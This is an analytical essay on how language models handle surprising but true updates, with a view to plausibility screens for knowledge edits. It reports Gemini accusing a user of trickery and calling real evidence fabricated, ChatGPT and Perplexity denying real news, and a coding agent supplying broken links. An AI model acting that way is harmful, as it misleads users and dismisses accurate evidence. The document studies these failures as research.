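Jhaveri and colleagues helped models in their number game by giving them two instructions drawn from psychologists' work with people. One was to test three numbers that were opposite in some respect to the last three the model had tried. The other was to work out two rules at once, the hidden rule and its complement. Among models that reason before answering, these instructions raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%.

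Reasoning alone didn't have this effect. When Qwen3-32B reasoned before each move, it solved more games (41% instead of 33%), but it proposed only 14 tests that could disprove its guess for every 100 that fitted it, compared with 50 without reasoning. The improvement seems to have come from better use of the test results rather than from more searching tests.

Jhaveri and colleagues also finetuned models on examples of the better behaviour. The improvement carried over to a different discovery game and to correcting wrong solutions in mathematics. A developer could try the same approach with edits. Before the screen scores a new answer, the model would search for evidence that its current answer is out of date. For the Vietnamese edit, it would search for recent mergers of provinces instead of pages that give the number as 63.

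## Observations of deployed models facing changes in the world

A deployed model can give an outdated answer because of ignorance, failure to look or disbelief. A model is ignorant of a change when its training text predates the change and it has no other source. For example, a chatbot without web access may say that Vietnam has 63 provinces because it has no information about the reform that changed the number. If the chatbot has a search tool but answers from memory, it has failed to look. Disbelief occurs when the evidence is already in front of the model and its output rejects it, as when a chatbot reads the National Assembly's resolution and calls it a forgery. The term describes the output and assumes nothing about the model's inner life.

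Only disbelief resembles what a plausibility screen does, which is to reject a claim after receiving it. Developers submit edits to correct ignorance, and a failure to look happens before any new claim reaches the model. A chatbot's denial of real news is therefore evidence about screens only if the chatbot had been given the news.

### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, tried Google's Gemini 3 on 17 November 2025, the day before its release. Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025) reports that the model insisted the year was 2024, the last year its pretraining text covered. When Karpathy told it the correct date, it replied that he was trying to trick it. He showed it news articles, images and screenshots of Google search results, but it called them fabricated and listed supposed signs of AI manipulation. Karpathy then noticed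 that he had forgotten to switch on the model's search tool. Once he did, the model checked the headlines, accepted the date and apologised.

This is plain disbelief, but the model didn't reject the news from every source. The articles and the headlines described much the same world but reached the model in different ways. A user can forge a screenshot much more easily than the results of the model's own search, so the search results deserved a higher likelihood ratio. A plausibility screen would not have taken this difference into account.

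The bigger mistake was in the model's prior about the current date. Companies release models months after the training text ends, and people keep using them afterward. *LLMLagBench* puts Grok-4's knowledge cutoff in late 2024 and its release in August 2025. For Claude Sonnet 4, the dates are December 2024 and May 2025. A model whose prior accounted for this delay would assign a high probability to running in a later year than the last one in its training text, so "it is November 2025" should be one of the less surprising claims a user could make.

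Earlier versions had the same problem. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one user showed the model a security camera picture, and it replied that the year was wrong. The user played along and convinced it that the messages were being sent from 2025 back to April 2024. Others in the thread noticed that the Gemini app gave the right date while the developer version did not, and attributed this to the app's search and date tools.

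Another thread, *Gemini 2.5 Time dysfunction continues*, quotes the model's review of a document that cited news from January and March 2025. The model gave the present date as 3 April 2025 but suggested that the document had been written from the future. It advised the author to recast those events as possibilities or projections if the document was meant to describe the present. Following this advice would have introduced errors into a correct document.

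### Right answers after wasted reasoning

By 2026 Gemini usually had search available, but its written reasoning still contained doubts about whether reports of recent events were real. In February a user of Gemini 3 Pro looked at the reasoning behind several of its answers. Asked who led the US Department of War, the model correctly named Pete Hegseth, but its reasoning had first treated the search results as suspicious because they were dated 2026 and described JD Vance as vice-president. It had also raised the possibility that the results were satire or came from an alternate reality. For other questions about current events, the reasoning included suggestions that the results were simulated, that someone was testing how the model handled invented scenarios, or that the user wanted a forecast presented as news. The user found that the model nearly always reached a reasonable answer.

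Part of the harm from disbelief is therefore wasted effort. The user waits longer and someone pays for the extra tokens, but the model does accept the truth in the end. This is less harmful than when a screen wrongly rejects a fact and keeps it out of the weights altogether. However, the model accepts the news for only one conversation and doubts it again in the next, much as Qwen3 learned from one-line edits to assume a fact only for a single question.

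The outcome is sometimes harmful. *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future* describes a user of Google's coding tool who was converting a website to another format when the model offered to add references for some statements about a war. Every link it supplied led to an error page. The model then explained that it had thought 2026 was in the future. The ordinary Gemini app found several good, current links when given the same task. Disbelief may have contributed to the error, but so did a failure to look, since the coding agent made up links when the app could find real ones.

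These reports come from people who noticed something odd and wrote about it, so we can't tell from them how often it happens. Someone has to run the same test many times to measure that.

### Where the date confusion came from

Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team measured "date confusion" in Gemini in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, published in June 2026. The team defined it as any statement, in the model's reasoning or its answer, that doubts whether it is really 2026. They gave Gemini 800 prompts asking for summaries of documents dated 2026 and had another model grade the results. Because the document is in the prompt, Gemini doesn't need to know about it beforehand or find it, so the test isolates disbelief well.

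They traced the trait to supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the stage after pretraining in which a developer trains a model on prompts paired with example responses, often written by another model, the teacher. The team looked there because its earlier study, Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*, had found that, on a range of safety tests, the finished versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash behaved much like versions that had gone through only pretraining and SFT. This suggested that the later stages of training mattered little for these traits.

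For the new experiment, they fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo 3, an open model that doesn't show date confusion. Only the responses changed between runs. One set was Olmo's original training responses, which came from two other open models. Gemini 3.1 Pro generated another set, and the Chinese models Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 generated one each.

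The date confusion depended on where the responses came from. It persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written them but not when they came from Olmo's data, and the runs with Kimi and GLM fitted the same pattern. When the team mixed Gemini and Olmo responses at random, the confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share. All these runs used the same pretrained model, with the same cutoff and lack of text about 2026, so ignorance of recent events is not enough to make a model disbelieve them.

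The team then singled out the 734 prompts for which either the Gemini or the Olmo response mentioned a date.

| Responses to the 734 date prompts | Responses to the other 9,266 | Date confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Olmo | Appears |
| Olmo | Gemini | Disappears |
| Prompts left out | Gemini | Almost unchanged |

The last row is surprising. Seven per cent of the data was enough to produce the trait or remove it, but deleting that seven per cent did very little. The team thinks the confusion comes most strongly from the date prompts but also fits the rest of Gemini's responses, so the model still learns it when those prompts are missing. They don't know how, but the model may infer a general character from the remaining responses or generalise from milder examples of doubt that the filter missed.

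Google ended up with a model that distrusts news from 2026, presumably without intending to. This distrust is something like an unplanned plausibility screen, and it is harder to manage than a planned one because the developer can't lower a threshold or switch it off. Removing the examples that looked responsible barely weakened it, but replacing them with better examples worked. A developer who wants a model to handle surprising news well should probably train it on examples of responses that do.

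An explicit screen might also be biased against recent dates, because it gets its probabilities from a model. If fine-tuning has lowered the probabilities that model assigns to recent events, the screen could reject edits about them more often than the developer intended, and the threshold would not show why. Scoring the same edits with the pretrained and fine-tuned models would show whether this happens. The DeepMind team graded written statements of doubt, which don't necessarily change with the probabilities a screen would use.

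The trait may not be limited to Google's models either. A reader who commented on Google DeepMind's post ran a quick test on two of Google's open Gemma models and on Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B. The Gemma models' responses expressed doubt about the date, but not much more than Qwen's did.

### The year a model states and the year its grammar implies

Telling the model the date is only a partial cure, according to van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* They distinguish the year a model states when asked from the year its verb tenses imply. To find the implied year, they gave models openings such as "In 2019 there" and compared the probability of a past-tense continuation ("was", "were") with that of a present or future one ("is", "are", "will"). The implied year is the first for which the past tense is less likely. Across 13 pretrained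 models, it differed from the end of the training data by about ten months on average.

The researchers then tried to move both years by adding a sentence to the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, that gave a target year as the current year. They tested 351 target years from 1900 to 2250. A small Olmo 2 model that they had trained with such a sentence stated the target year 94.6% of the time, but its implied year matched the target only 1.7% of the time and always stayed between 2019 and 2030. Of nine newer models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen3.5 families, four shifted their implied year correctly for fewer than 2% of the targets. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, did so for 53% and always stated the right year.

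Editing the weights could change either the year the model stated or the year its verb tenses implied, but not both at once. An edit aimed at the tenses brought the implied year to within six years of every target tested, but left the stated year at 2022 or 2023. An edit aimed at the stated year changed that year but not the implied one.

These results suggest that adding today's date to a screen's prompt, so that it judges claims as of that date, could change what the model says about the year without changing much of what it finds likely. The model might then give a sentence such as "In 2026 there were 34 provinces in Vietnam" a lower probability because of its past tense alone, regardless of the number. Van Adrichem and colleagues measured only verb tense, in models of at most 27 billion weights, so the size of this penalty for factual claims in larger models is unknown. A similar effect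 could explain the document review in which Gemini 2.5 gave the right date and still placed the previous month's news in the future, but they didn't test that model.

### ChatGPT, Perplexity and the capture of Maduro

On 3 January 2026, the United States attacked Venezuela. Hours later, President Trump announced that American forces had captured its president, Nicolás Maduro, and flown him out of the country, as Fortune (2026) reported that day. Brian Barrett, the executive editor of *Wired*, asked several chatbots about the news. ChatGPT's reply began "That didn't happen." It then blamed "sensational headlines" and "social media misinformation" for the user's supposed confusion, according to Marcus in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*. Perplexity, a search-based chatbot, also rejected the premise of the question and attributed such claims to misinformation or hypothetical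 scenarios. Claude and Google's chatbot got the story right.

The two denials read like disbelief, but neither *Wired* nor the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University said in their published explanations that the chatbots had seen the news. *Wired* called the answers expected behaviour and attributed them to the knowledge cutoff, which was September 2024 for the version of ChatGPT it used. The Tow Center disagreed, in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). When its researchers asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center concluded that ChatGPT had not used its search tool the first time. Search is slow and expensive, and chatbot companies use automated routing, with unpublished rules, to decide which questions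 need it.

The Tow Center's comparison doesn't show that routing is erratic, because OpenAI may have changed something in between. Marcus got a correct answer from ChatGPT a couple of hours after the denial and assumed that the company had patched the problem. By 5 January, Republic World (2026) also found that most of the four chatbots it tried were accurate. Whether the later correct answer came from luck or a patch, ChatGPT's knowledge cutoff was presumably the same before and after. The denial required both the cutoff, which explains what ChatGPT said from memory, and the missing search, which left it relying on memory.

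A model can also say that it doesn't know about an event instead of denying it. *LLMLagBench* prompts models to write "I don't know" when they don't know an answer. On questions about events after the last cutoff it detected in each model, Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 95% of the time and Grok-4 77%, but GPT-OSS-120B only 32% and the small Gemma 3 4B 13%. ChatGPT and Perplexity could likewise have said that their information was too old. Perplexity's reply described Maduro as president "as of late 2025", which was a warning sign of this.

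Something like a screen may have operated before the search stage. Perplexity's spokesperson told *Wired* that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud", and the Tow Center takes this to mean that the wording or context led the system to spend less computing power on it. The company didn't say what set off the flag. If it was the unlikeliness of the event, the system was screening questions for plausibility and putting less effort into the ones that most needed a search. A sensible rule would check a claim more thoroughly the less plausible it seems. More searching wouldn't fully solve the problem, because chatbots also repeat false news that they find.

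A wary system would have had some reason to be suspicious that day. *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated*, a fact-check from the European Broadcasting Union, used a watermark detector to show that Google's AI tools had produced some of the widely shared pictures. But the capture was real, so a check that treats a forged picture as proof that the event it depicts did not happen would have reached the wrong conclusion. Gemini 3 might have made the same mistake if it had been shown these images.

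### Search results that models don't open

The Maduro incident doesn't show how much each cause contributes in general. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) comes closer to an answer. It tests models on 225 facts, in areas such as sport, finance and drug labelling, that changed after 16 February 2026, the latest training cutoff among those models. From memory, GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 series, answered 24 of 103 open questions correctly. With its normal web search, 93.5% of its answers to open questions were correct, excluding those in which it declined to answer, so search makes up for most of what the model doesn't know.

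Many of the remaining errors involve a failure to look closely. In 54% of the cases where Luna searched, it opened none of the pages it found and relied on the short extracts in the results list. On 8 August 2026, for example, the researchers asked it whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. It ran one search, opened none of the 18 results and said he was, citing an outdated article on PayPal's own site. Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March.

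The researchers then gave Luna and six set-ups of open models identical saved search results. Answers based on extracts alone were outdated 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it. That difference could partly reflect the kinds of questions that models answer without opening a page. So the researchers compared models that had to find the right page with the same models when the page was already in the prompt, using 50 claims about sport.

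| Model | Endorsed the outdated claim when it had to find the page | Endorsed it with the page in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 14 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 11 of 47 | 1 of 50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16 of 49 | 8 of 49 |

Gemma had not opened a page in any of its 14 failures, and all of them disappeared once it had the page. For the much smaller Qwen model, eight failures, or half, remained. Of the failures in Qwen's row, only those eight could count as disbelief.

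Even there, a model that gives an outdated answer may not have disbelieved the new evidence. Walters and colleagues examined three models layer by layer on questions about footballers who had changed clubs. The prompt named the old club in a list of facts and included the player's current Wikipedia page, which named the new one. When Qwen3-8B gave the outdated answer, the new club had ranked ahead early in the upper layers and the old club overtook it only in the final ones, so the page had influenced the model without determining its answer. Gemini 3, by contrast, wrote out reasons for thinking the evidence was fake. The layer analysis doesn't establish what causes the late reversal, and because the prompt itself asserted the old club, the page conflicted with another text as well as with the model's memory.

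Two of the three models thus accepted a surprising truth almost every time they had the page. A developer who screened the same facts by prior plausibility would ignore the page. From memory, Luna gave the current answer to only 24 of the 103 open questions, so the screen could reject up to 79 true updates. The number rejected would depend on the threshold and on how much probability Luna gave to answers it didn't choose.

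### Knowing the new map and answering from the old one

Phan and Nguyen's tests of 67 models on the Vietnamese reform provide the most detailed record of how models handle a single large change. The tests mainly used short questions about old addresses, such as which province contains Hòa Hiệp commune in Xuyên Mộc district, Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu. The answer used to be Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu and is now Ho Chi Minh City. To find out which models had information about the reform, Phan and Nguyen began the questions with "after the 2025 reorganisation". A model passed if it then gave the new province for at least half of the communes whose province had merged into one with a different name.

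At least 20 models passed. Most of the others failed because they lacked information about the new provinces. Of the 26 open models that the researchers ran on their own or rented machines, 25 gave the new province for at most 5% of the communes, regardless of how the question began.

When the question had no introduction, 14 of the 20 models that passed gave the new province alone for at most 11% of the communes. Between 14% and 100% of their answers, depending on the model, named only the old province. Most models named the new province much more often when the question began with "as of" and a recent month and year, and six did so for every commune. A few improved much less. Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, reached only 20% with the date but 78% when the question mentioned the reform.

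The date settles which period the question is about, since both answers were correct in their time. It gives no evidence for the reform, so a model that found the merger of Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu with Ho Chi Minh City too far-fetched would have no reason to accept it on being told the month. The plain answers therefore probably don't reflect resistance to an implausible change.

The models were also not merely guessing that something must have changed, which the questions about provinces that kept their territory served to check. For DeepSeek, GPT-6, GPT-5.5 and most of the larger Claude models, neither the date nor the mention of the reform moved those answers by more than three percentage points. Three models that had failed the knowledge test started guessing new provinces when the question mentioned a reorganisation, one of them correctly 43% of the time, but with only a date they stayed at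 8% or below.

Some models also mentioned the change without being asked. Claude Fable 5.1 gave the new province alone in only 2% of its plain answers, but in 70% it named the old province and then added what had happened to it, which suggests that it hadn't rejected the news.

Phan and Nguyen suggest that models may give the old answer because there is so much more text about the old map. The wording of the question can also matter, since someone who names an abolished district might be asking about the old system. To test this, they asked about communes by their new names, with no district. Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 then put the new province first 85% to 93% of the time, so the old address in the question had led these two to answer under the old system. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave the old province for 82% of the names that had also existed before the reform. Such a model gives the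 old answer by default. This is closest to a failure to look, except that the missing information was in the model's own memory.

This default could lead a screen to reject a true claim as implausible. A model that had learned about the reform might still assign a low probability to the undated claim that Hòa Hiệp is in Ho Chi Minh City, so the screen might reject an edit that repeated what the model had already learned. Scoring the claim with its date would address this problem.

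### Where to put the date

Phan and Nguyen put today's date in the system prompt of 12 models that answered without reasoning, and ten of them still gave only the old province for 68% to 100% of the communes. An "as of" date in the question worked better for all eight models they tested both ways, although for one the difference was small enough to be chance. With reasoning, seven of eight models never gave only the old province in answer to the dated question. A screen that gets its date only from the system prompt may therefore gain little from it, which fits what van Adrichem and colleagues found for verb tense.

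Letting models look up the date hardly helped. Phan and Nguyen offered six models a tool that returns today's date, without telling them to use it. Five never called it. The sixth, GPT-6-Luna, called it for 29% of the questions but still gave the old province every time, even after checking the date.

Adding a date to the question also lowered the accuracy of Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 by about 20 points on communes that had not changed province, which the models began to place in neighbouring provinces. A date can make false changes seem more plausible as well as true ones, so a developer who adds dates to a screen should measure false acceptances again.

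Some facts need more than one date. Liu, Cao and Li (2026), in *RAG or Learning?*, built a benchmark from changes between January 2024 and October 2025. In one example, Larry Ellison overtakes Elon Musk as the world's richest person on 10 September 2025 and loses the title the next day. An edit naming Ellison was true for a day, and without a date it would be false by the time most developers had processed it. Liu and colleagues report that most existing methods of keeping models current, by retrieving documents or by further training, handle sequences like this poorly. Some methods lose older knowledge and others mix up the order of events.

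### How models respond when they see the new map

Models that could report the main change could not always report its consequences. DeepSeek, GLM-5.3, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Muse-Glimmer-30B could name the new province for 68% to 84% of the affected communes, but could give the commune's new name for at most 4% of those that had been renamed. A developer would still have to supply thousands of these names as edits, and a screen that scores edits one by one would rate nearly all of them improbable.

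Phan and Nguyen also gave some models passages to read, so that answering required neither prior knowledge of the reform nor a search. Seven small models with no knowledge of the reform had answered at most 1% of questions correctly from memory when both the commune and its province had changed. With a passage describing the new structure, they answered 71% to 98% of a broader set of questions correctly. When the researchers added an old passage next to the new one, 14% to 30% of the models' answers were outdated, and dating each passage reduced this by at most four percentage points. Under the same conditions, at most 5% of answers were outdated for five models with prior knowledge of the reform, but these models were also larger or came from other companies, so prior knowledge may not be the reason.

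The runs with the new passage alone come closest to measuring a rate of disbelief. In those runs, 2% to 19% of the small models' answers were outdated, compared with less than 1% for the five other models. These figures are upper limits on disbelief because they include misreadings. When Phan and Nguyen asked one of the small models, Qwen3.5-2B, to convert addresses, it mostly copied the old address from the question, and it did much better when they removed the Vietnamese accents. Its errors on that task are therefore not evidence that a plausibility screen would reject the reform.

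## Records of revision in science and medicine

No institution can settle a scientific question by vote, the way Vietnam's National Assembly settles how many provinces the country has. Researchers often announce discoveries that turn out to be wrong. If nearly all surprising scientific claims were false, a screen that rejected them would lose few truths. Large replication projects give the best estimate of how strongly surprise indicates error.

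### How often surprising findings hold up

The Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals and reported the results in *Estimating the Reproducibility of Psychological Science* (2015). Of the original studies, 97% had found a statistically significant result, but only 36% of the repetitions did. Raters had scored how surprising each original finding was, and more surprising findings replicated less often (correlation −0.24).

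Plausibility therefore carries some information about truth, at least in psychology. But a correlation of −0.24 means that surprise accounts for only about 6% of the variation in outcomes. In Slocum and colleagues' models, plausibility accounted for about 60% of the variation in how well false claims took hold. The comparison is rough, because the two studies used different claims and measured plausibility differently, but it suggests that plausibility may be a much better guide to what a model will absorb than to what is true.

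Researchers who can draw on everything they know about a study do better at predicting whether its findings will replicate. In several replication projects, researchers traded contracts that paid out if a finding replicated, so the price reflected how likely the traders thought replication was. Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021) pooled four such projects in *Predicting Replicability*. The markets predicted the outcome correctly for 73% of 103 findings, of which roughly half replicated. A survey of the researchers did almost as well, at 71%.

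These traders could read the original papers, so their prices reflected the strength of the evidence as well as the plausibility of the claim. Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020) separated the two in *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*. They asked 233 people without a doctorate in psychology to predict whether 27 well-known studies would replicate. People who saw only a short description of each study were right 59% of the time, compared with 67% for those who also learned how strong the original evidence was. Like the first group, a plausibility screen judges a claim without seeing the strength of the evidence, although a language model knows more than most people in that group.

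Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015), in *Using Prediction Markets to Estimate the Reproducibility of Scientific Research*, used market prices to infer how probable each hypothesis was before anyone had tested it. The median was 9%. The original positive result raised it to 56%, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 13. For findings that then passed a large replication, the median was about 98%. If a model gave these hypotheses the same priors, a screen with a 10% threshold would reject more than half of them, even after a successful replication.

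A failed replication doesn't prove that the original claim was false, and psychology may not be typical of science. These projects also tested only findings that had already passed a journal's review. A developer who accepts edits from anyone would receive a larger share of false claims, and surprise might then be a stronger sign of error.

### Polanyi's defence of scientific orthodoxy

The chemist Michael Polanyi's theory of adsorption, the process by which a gas collects on a solid surface, was wrongly rejected. He published it during the First World War, proposing that the surface attracts gas molecules from some distance away, so that several layers can build up, and that the inner layers don't weaken the pull on the outer ones. Physicists were then coming to see the forces between molecules as electrical, and the first layer should have blocked an electrical force of the kind they had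 in mind. Einstein criticised the theory on these grounds at a meeting in Berlin, and most chemists preferred Irving Langmuir's rival theory, which had a single layer. In 1930 Polanyi and the physicist Fritz London used quantum mechanics to show that the first layer doesn't block the forces involved, but the theory remained out of favour for many years.

Polanyi looked back on this in a 1963 essay in *Science*, *The Potential Theory of Adsorption*. He did not think the mistake could have been avoided. He argued that "there must be at all times a predominantly accepted scientific view", and that scientists must presume that evidence against it is wrong even when they can't explain it. Otherwise, he thought, journals would print so much nonsense that they would become worthless. He acknowledged that disregarding contrary evidence had often proved disastrous, and he wanted science to tolerate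 some dissent, but he didn't think his own case showed that the balance was wrong.

This is a good argument for some kind of screen, even though Polanyi had every reason to dislike one. Like Hume's argument about miracles, it gives the accepted view an initial advantage over any single report. But it also depends on features of science that a plausibility screen lacks. Polanyi's critics explained that his theory conflicted with what physicists believed about electrical forces. When that belief changed, he and London could see that the objection no longer held, and his early papers were still in libraries for anyone who wanted to reconsider them. A screen leaves neither a reason nor a record unless the developer adds them. A developer could keep the refused edits and rescore them all whenever the model accepts a related one. In Polanyi's case, an edit about quantum forces in 1930 would have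 prompted a rescoring of his theory of adsorption.

Historians write far more about rejected theories that later succeeded than about the many that failed, so stories like this can make surprising claims seem more reliable than they are.

### Surprising results that deserved doubt

In September 2011, physicists on the OPERA experiment in Italy reported that neutrinos from CERN, 730 kilometres away, had arrived about 60 nanoseconds earlier than light would have. This implied a speed about one part in 40,000 faster than light, which relativity rules out. Random fluctuation in the measurements would produce such a result about once in a billion times.

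Most physicists still expected an error, and they were right. The OPERA team later found a badly connected optical cable and a faulty clock, and another experiment in the same laboratory measured neutrinos travelling at the speed of light. The one-in-a-billion figure covered only random fluctuations. If undetected timing faults spoil one in a hundred such experiments, the report is at most 100 times as likely if neutrinos can travel faster than light as it is if they can't. A prior probability of one in a million would then rise to at most about one in 10,000.

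The low prior came from good evidence. Neutrinos from a supernova had arrived in 1987 within hours of its light, after travelling for some 168,000 years. At the speed OPERA reported, they would have arrived about four years before the light. Physicists checked the equipment and repeated the measurement instead of simply rejecting the report, and so found out why the result was wrong.

The same source can also be wrong about one surprising claim and right about the next. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to Live in the Future (2026), Thomas Bloom, who runs a database of these problems, showed within days that the model had only found solutions in published papers. Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted it.

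Seven months later, OpenAI had a real result. Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to OpenAI, mathematicians believed for decades that this number could grow only slightly faster than n, because nobody had found an arrangement much better than a square grid. An OpenAI model found arrangements that exceed this limit for infinitely many values of n. Bloom co-signed the companion paper. A developer might reasonably have trusted the company less after October, but this time mathematicians had a proof to examine.

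### Multiplying faster than anyone expected

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released AI-written papers on 372 open mathematical problems. One of the papers contradicts a belief about multiplication that appears in years of technical text.

The method taught in schools multiplies two n-digit numbers in about n² steps. The Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov conjectured that no method could do fundamentally better, but in 1960 Anatoly Karatsuba, aged 23, found one that takes about n to the power 1.585. According to Scientific American, it multiplies two 1,000-digit numbers using fewer than 57,000 single-digit multiplications instead of a million. In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen got close to n log n steps and conjectured that n log n was possible. Harvey and van der Hoeven (2021) proved them right in *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)*.

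Most experts thought that multiplying two n-digit numbers required at least about n log n steps. The new algorithm takes about n(log n)^(1−ε) steps, where ε is a positive constant that the paper first gave as 2^−182. Even for numbers with a trillion digits, the two formulas differ by less than one part in 10^54, so nobody will use the algorithm to save time. It matters because it shows that n log n is not the limit. Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, called the bound "utterly ridiculous" and said that most of the other startling results in the release "were at least supposed to be true".

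If a screen used a model trained on text from before October 2026, its decision would depend heavily on how the developer worded the edit. "The fastest known method takes fewer than n log n steps" reports a new record, and the older text describes several earlier ones. "n log n is not the limit for multiplication" follows from that claim, but it would probably score lower because it contradicts the expert view in the older text.

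The second claim shouldn't have scored very low either. No one had proved that n log n was the limit, and Kolmogorov's similar belief had already proved wrong. A well-calibrated model would distinguish a theorem from a conjecture that most experts believe, but its training text may present both in the same confident tone. An older article in Communications of the ACM, for example, says that no one thought multiplication could be done in roughly n steps. The new algorithm isn't that fast, but a model could easily have learned the skepticism along with the fact.

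Other results in the release show that expert opinion is useful but fallible. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, lists several from theoretical computer science. Nobody had seriously doubted the result that randomness gives no extra power to programs with very little memory. The release also proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which says that certain optimisation problems are hard even to approximate, and on which experts were divided. A result on building quantum operations with the help of a classical lookup device was the opposite of what most of Aaronson's colleagues expected. A plausibility screen would easily pass the first result and be most likely to reject the last.

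Matrix multiplication shows how a single line of research can produce both kinds of edit. The number of steps needed to multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers grows roughly as n to some power. OpenAI's October release lowered the best known power from about 2.37 to 9/4, which fit the common view that the true value is 2. In November the company proved that no method can do better than 9/4. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues expressing "extreme confidence" in 2. A screen could therefore have accepted the October edit and refused the November one.

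### What a proof checker adds

Some of these papers come with proofs written in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. The evidence then no longer depends on who sent it, so a valid Lean proof from a prankster establishes a theorem as well as one from OpenAI.

Suppose a model gives a 2% chance that multiplication can be done faster than n log n, and the screen rejects edits below 5%. The screen would reject this one. If an ordinary written proof is 50 times as likely to appear when the claim is true as when it is false, seeing one raises the odds from 1 to 49 to about even. If that ratio is 5,000 for a Lean proof, the odds instead rise to about 100 to 1, or a probability of 99%. These ratios are invented, but the real one should be much larger for a Lean proof than for a written proof, since an error in the reasoning can't easily pass the checker. A developer can also run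 the checker without consulting the model.

The ratio isn't infinite, because the Lean code may prove something other than the claim. A person still has to compare the formal statement with the original problem. This is easy for one major result, about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, note that the paper on this result is 199 pages long, but the formal statement takes nine lines and uses a standard definition. Four days after the release, they reported that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements in general matched the original problems. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) adds that Lean has had a soundness bug and that AI-written code needs further tests before anyone relies on it.

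Only part of the release had this protection. Leech and colleagues counted a complete Lean certificate for 42% of the 372 problems. By their count, OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which they describe as normal for advanced mathematics. According to Xena, the three retracted papers had no Lean proofs and shared a sign error. Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, quotes OpenAI's warning that some of the unformalised results "could have issues". The error rates are low for claims on such hard problems and would justify a fairly high likelihood ratio for this source even without a checker, but people had not yet had time to find all the mistakes. The day after the release, Aaronson wrote that humans had understood hardly any of the proofs.

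As far as Harvey knew on 20 October, the multiplication paper was among those without a Lean proof. He had helped to design the previous best algorithm, so he was one of the few people equipped to judge the new one, but he gave up trying to read the paper. Instead, he had Claude Fable 5.1 explain it, questioned the model for two weeks, and came to think the result plausible. He also expected that thousands of other AI systems had examined the argument and that he would have heard if they had found it wrong. He said a Lean proof would greatly increase his confidence, provided an expert had checked the definitions and the main statement.

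Harvey started with a prior similar to the one in the older text but came to take the claim seriously. Fable read the paper and judged it correct within a few minutes. A model can therefore assess an argument for a claim that, considered alone, looks implausible.

Independent checking can be quick once a formal proof exists. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, reports that an outsider had rebuilt and rechecked the Lean proof of a related November result about a week after its release. Aaronson (2026), in *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, reports that an AI had proved a conjecture about quantum computing that he and Andris Ambainis made in 2009. He hadn't yet understood the proof, but he believed it because it had a Lean certificate and other experts had gone through it. In 2019 he had blogged about an earlier attempted proof that turned out to be wrong. The conjecture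 was as plausible to him in 2019 as in 2026, so he could not have used its plausibility to decide which proof to accept.

Few scientific claims can have such a certificate. No program can check that a drug works, so medicine depends on trials that can conflict and on reviewers who change their conclusions as new trials appear.

### How often medical conclusions change

Cochrane publishes systematic reviews, which assess all the good studies on a medical question together. Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, collected 16,501 Cochrane review abstracts from 2000 to January 2024. They had a language model turn each abstract into a question with a verdict of supported, refuted or not enough information. For 1,535 questions, the review had more than one version, and the verdict had changed for 512 of these, a third. Those 512 questions form MedChangeQA, and two annotators,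 one a physician, checked all their verdicts.

In 2011, for instance, a review found too little evidence to say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary tract infections in children. By 2019 the conclusion was that the drugs may help, but that the benefit may be small and has to be weighed against growing resistance to them.

These counts give a rough prior for medical revision. The 1,535 questions have 4,379 reviews, so 2,844 are updates. If at least 512 of those changed the verdict, the rate is at least 18% per update. An update can change the verdict to only two others, so each should have a prior of about 9% on average. A calibrated screen with a 1% threshold would therefore accept most of these changes. The Vietnamese total was a harder case because it had 62 possible new values. The 18% wouldn't apply to medical knowledge in general, because Cochrane tends to update reviews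 on questions where new evidence is arriving.

Most of the changes were also not reversals. Verdicts of "not enough information" fell from 237 to 160, while "supported" rose from 152 to 221 and "refuted" from 123 to 131. A model should usually rate a finding that fills a gap as more plausible than one that overturns an established treatment.

Vladika and colleagues asked eight models all 512 questions without giving them any evidence. They scored the answers against both the older and the latest verdicts using F1, which combines the share of a model's answers for a verdict that are right with the share of that verdict's true cases that the model finds. The scores below are averages over the three verdicts, out of 100.

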